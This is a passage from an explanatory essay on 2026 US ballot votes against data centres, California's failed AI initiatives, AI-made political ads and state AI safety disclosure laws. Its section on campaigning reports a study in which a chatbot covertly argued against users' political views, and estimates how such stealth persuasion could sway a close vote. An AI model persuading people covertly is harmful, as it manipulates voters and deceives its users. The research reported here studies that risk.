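| Planning rules that did not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

(The remaining measure, which requires developers to offer a financial guarantee before they receive tax breaks, passed with 87 per cent of the vote.) The only measure to fail was a planning rule in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Such a rule could protect a town against many future developments, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but voters were much keener to stop a building they could picture.

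These towns were not a random sample. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens started more than half of the measures, and they had most reason to do so where opposition was already strong. Still, in national exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, including 62 per cent of Republicans in the CBS figures that Lundry quotes.

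CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few Americans said they knew a lot about data centres. A resident can object to noise or a higher bill without knowing how a language model works, but she needs some idea of how likely these are and what the town would gain in return.

### Bills, water and the right to a say

Residents' stated worries were mostly local. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on power grids. In Florida, an organiser told Mahoney that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Mahoney also describes a longer fight over pollution, in which Black residents of Memphis, Tennessee, challenged the effects of a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI.

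A national survey of 1,952 registered voters in late October asked what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills came first at 23 per cent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid, both at 15 per cent, and water use at 13 per cent. About half named bills, the grid or water, compared with the 15 per cent who named AI. OpenAI, which paid for the survey, has an interest in the public being angry about bills rather than its products.

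In a poll Lundry quotes, New Jersey voters split 40–40 on data centres across the country, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. Someone who wants to slow down AI has as much reason to oppose a data centre in Texas as one near her home. The 25-point difference between national and local opposition therefore suggests that many opponents object to the location more than to the computing.

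A ban on data centres protects a town from noise and heavy water use on its own land, but it does much less about residents' first worry, higher electricity bills. Electricity companies usually spread the cost of new lines and power stations over a whole service area. If the developer builds in the next town, residents may pay the higher bill anyway and lose the tax revenue. Residents would need a rule that makes data centres pay for the extra capacity they use, and normally only a state can impose one.

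The votes still called for foresight, because residents had to consider drawbacks that would last for decades. They could also reasonably doubt a developer's promises. Researchers could check some of the residents' predictions by comparing water use, noise and tax revenue in towns that banned data centres with those in similar towns that built them. But we can learn very little from the votes about what people think should happen with advanced AI, because nobody asked residents about that.

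Voters also wanted to be consulted. In the survey paid for by OpenAI, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 per cent who cited the data centres themselves. In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 per cent of voters chose to reverse the decision, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. In Piqua, also in Ohio, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

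It is harder to say whether the issue decided larger elections. The October survey asked a random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said yes. Of the whole sample, 3 per cent called data centres the most important issue.

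Politicians can respond to voters before an election, though. Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor of Texas after promising to stop approving new data centres until the state had passed laws on water, electricity and air. In September, her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If they all act, the country may build AI more slowly because voters worried about their electricity bills. Companies might also build in other states or abroad.

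### The AI measures that voters never saw

Californians nearly got to vote directly on AI. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* describes the proposals, which date from late 2025. Two were rival measures on children and chatbots, one from the head of Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, and the other from OpenAI. The other three would have created public bodies to supervise AI companies. One of them, the AI Safety Commission, could have denied a company permission to expand its systems' capabilities.

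In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival proposals. The merged version would have banned advertising targeted at children and required yearly safety audits. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety and other civil society groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that it protected the company and limited families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media's original version would have allowed new penalties in lawsuits over actual harm.

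This vote would have been difficult for anyone relying on cues from groups they trust or distrust. A parent who distrusts OpenAI would have leaned towards no, and a parent who trusts Common Sense Media towards yes. A parent who trusts child safety groups in general would have found them on both sides.

None of the proposals reached the ballot. Each needed 546,651 signatures, which would cost about $8.2 million to collect at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, before any advertising. California Secretary of State records show that three AI initiatives failed in July and August 2026, including one whose provisions match the merged measure. Another, probably the closest any electorate has come to voting on the pace of advanced AI, would have required some AI developers to get a state board's approval before "materially expanding technological capabilities". It covered only nonprofits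 that had become companies or moved assets into one, which fits OpenAI but not Google.

Instead, the legislature acted on chatbots. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September the governor signed a set of laws on children's internet use that limit chatbot sessions. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI helped negotiate one of them, named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. The threat of an initiative may have made the company and the legislators more willing to compromise.

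Campaigners in Ohio had a similar problem when they tried to add a ban on large data centres to the state constitution. They fell short of the required 413,000 signatures, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Kasler (2026) explains in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout in November has therefore made a 2027 attempt harder, even though the same voters overwhelmingly backed local restrictions.

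### Machines that campaign

AI has also changed how campaigns reach voters. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending for the November elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and that about 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups linked to the Republicans. The spending was still under 2 per cent of the roughly $10.8 billion that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had projected for the two-year election cycle.

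Some of these advertisements used AI only in place of stock footage, while others showed a candidate saying things he had never said. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The spending figures don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. A fake speech could especially harm people who vote by cue, because it can give them a false idea of which side a politician or company is on.

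Conversation may be more persuasive than video. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people who just want to end a conversation with a chatbot are less likely to give money than to say they agree.

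People usually know that a campaign's AI is meant to persuade them, but a chatbot they use for other things could try to influence them secretly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without saying that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

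So secret persuasion seems weak, perhaps because users of a general chatbot rarely bring up any one policy. But a small effect can still decide a close vote if it reaches enough people. Zwentendorf's supporters needed another 0.47 per cent of voters. If a 21-point shift in opinion meant that 21 in every 100 people changed their votes, an open campaign would have needed to talk to about 2.2 per cent of the electorate. A secret campaign with a 1-point effect would have needed to talk to 47 per cent. Most campaigns could not reach that many people, but a company whose chatbot half the country uses could.

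This calculation is generous to the persuaders, because attitudes move more easily than votes, the effect may fade before election day, and the other side can use the same tools. In the experiments on AI literacy, short warnings about AI also roughly halved its influence. Persuasion on this scale could not have reversed most of the data-centre votes, where the losing side would have needed to win over more than a fifth of the electorate.

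### Decisions that never reach the ballot

Many of the most important decisions about AI are much harder for voters to see than the data centres that towns voted to ban. A company decides privately how large a model to train, which staff warnings to take seriously, and whether to use the model internally before releasing it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. People who judge AI by public chatbots are therefore judging an older and weaker technology than the one that may most need rules.

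Voters can influence these decisions through ordinary elections only if candidates take a position on them. Several of the leading AI companies are based in California, yet CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that neither main candidate for governor would commit to firm policies on AI safety before the election. Californians who cared mainly about that issue had no obvious candidate to vote for.

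Some states now require companies to disclose more. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares two of the main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company the law covers.

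These laws help officials more than voters. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, which may keep the details confidential and publishes an anonymized yearly summary. Companies must also send summaries to the office of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, so officials should learn about dangers from unreleased systems. Voters can read the published frameworks in which companies describe their plans, but most people can't tell whether a company is following its framework. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors' findings could give voters something like the cue that Californians had in 1988, if companies can't choose lenient auditors.

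Some incidents may fall outside the present rules. La (2026) reports in *Is one death from AI too many?* that Californian legislators want to require companies to disclose when they lose control of AI agents.

Voters have even less power over foreign developers. Austrians could keep a reactor from starting because it stood in Austria, but they had no vote on the reactors just across their borders. AI models cross borders much more easily than electricity does. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download, Californians can forbid local businesses to use it, but they can't make the company explain how it tested the model, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
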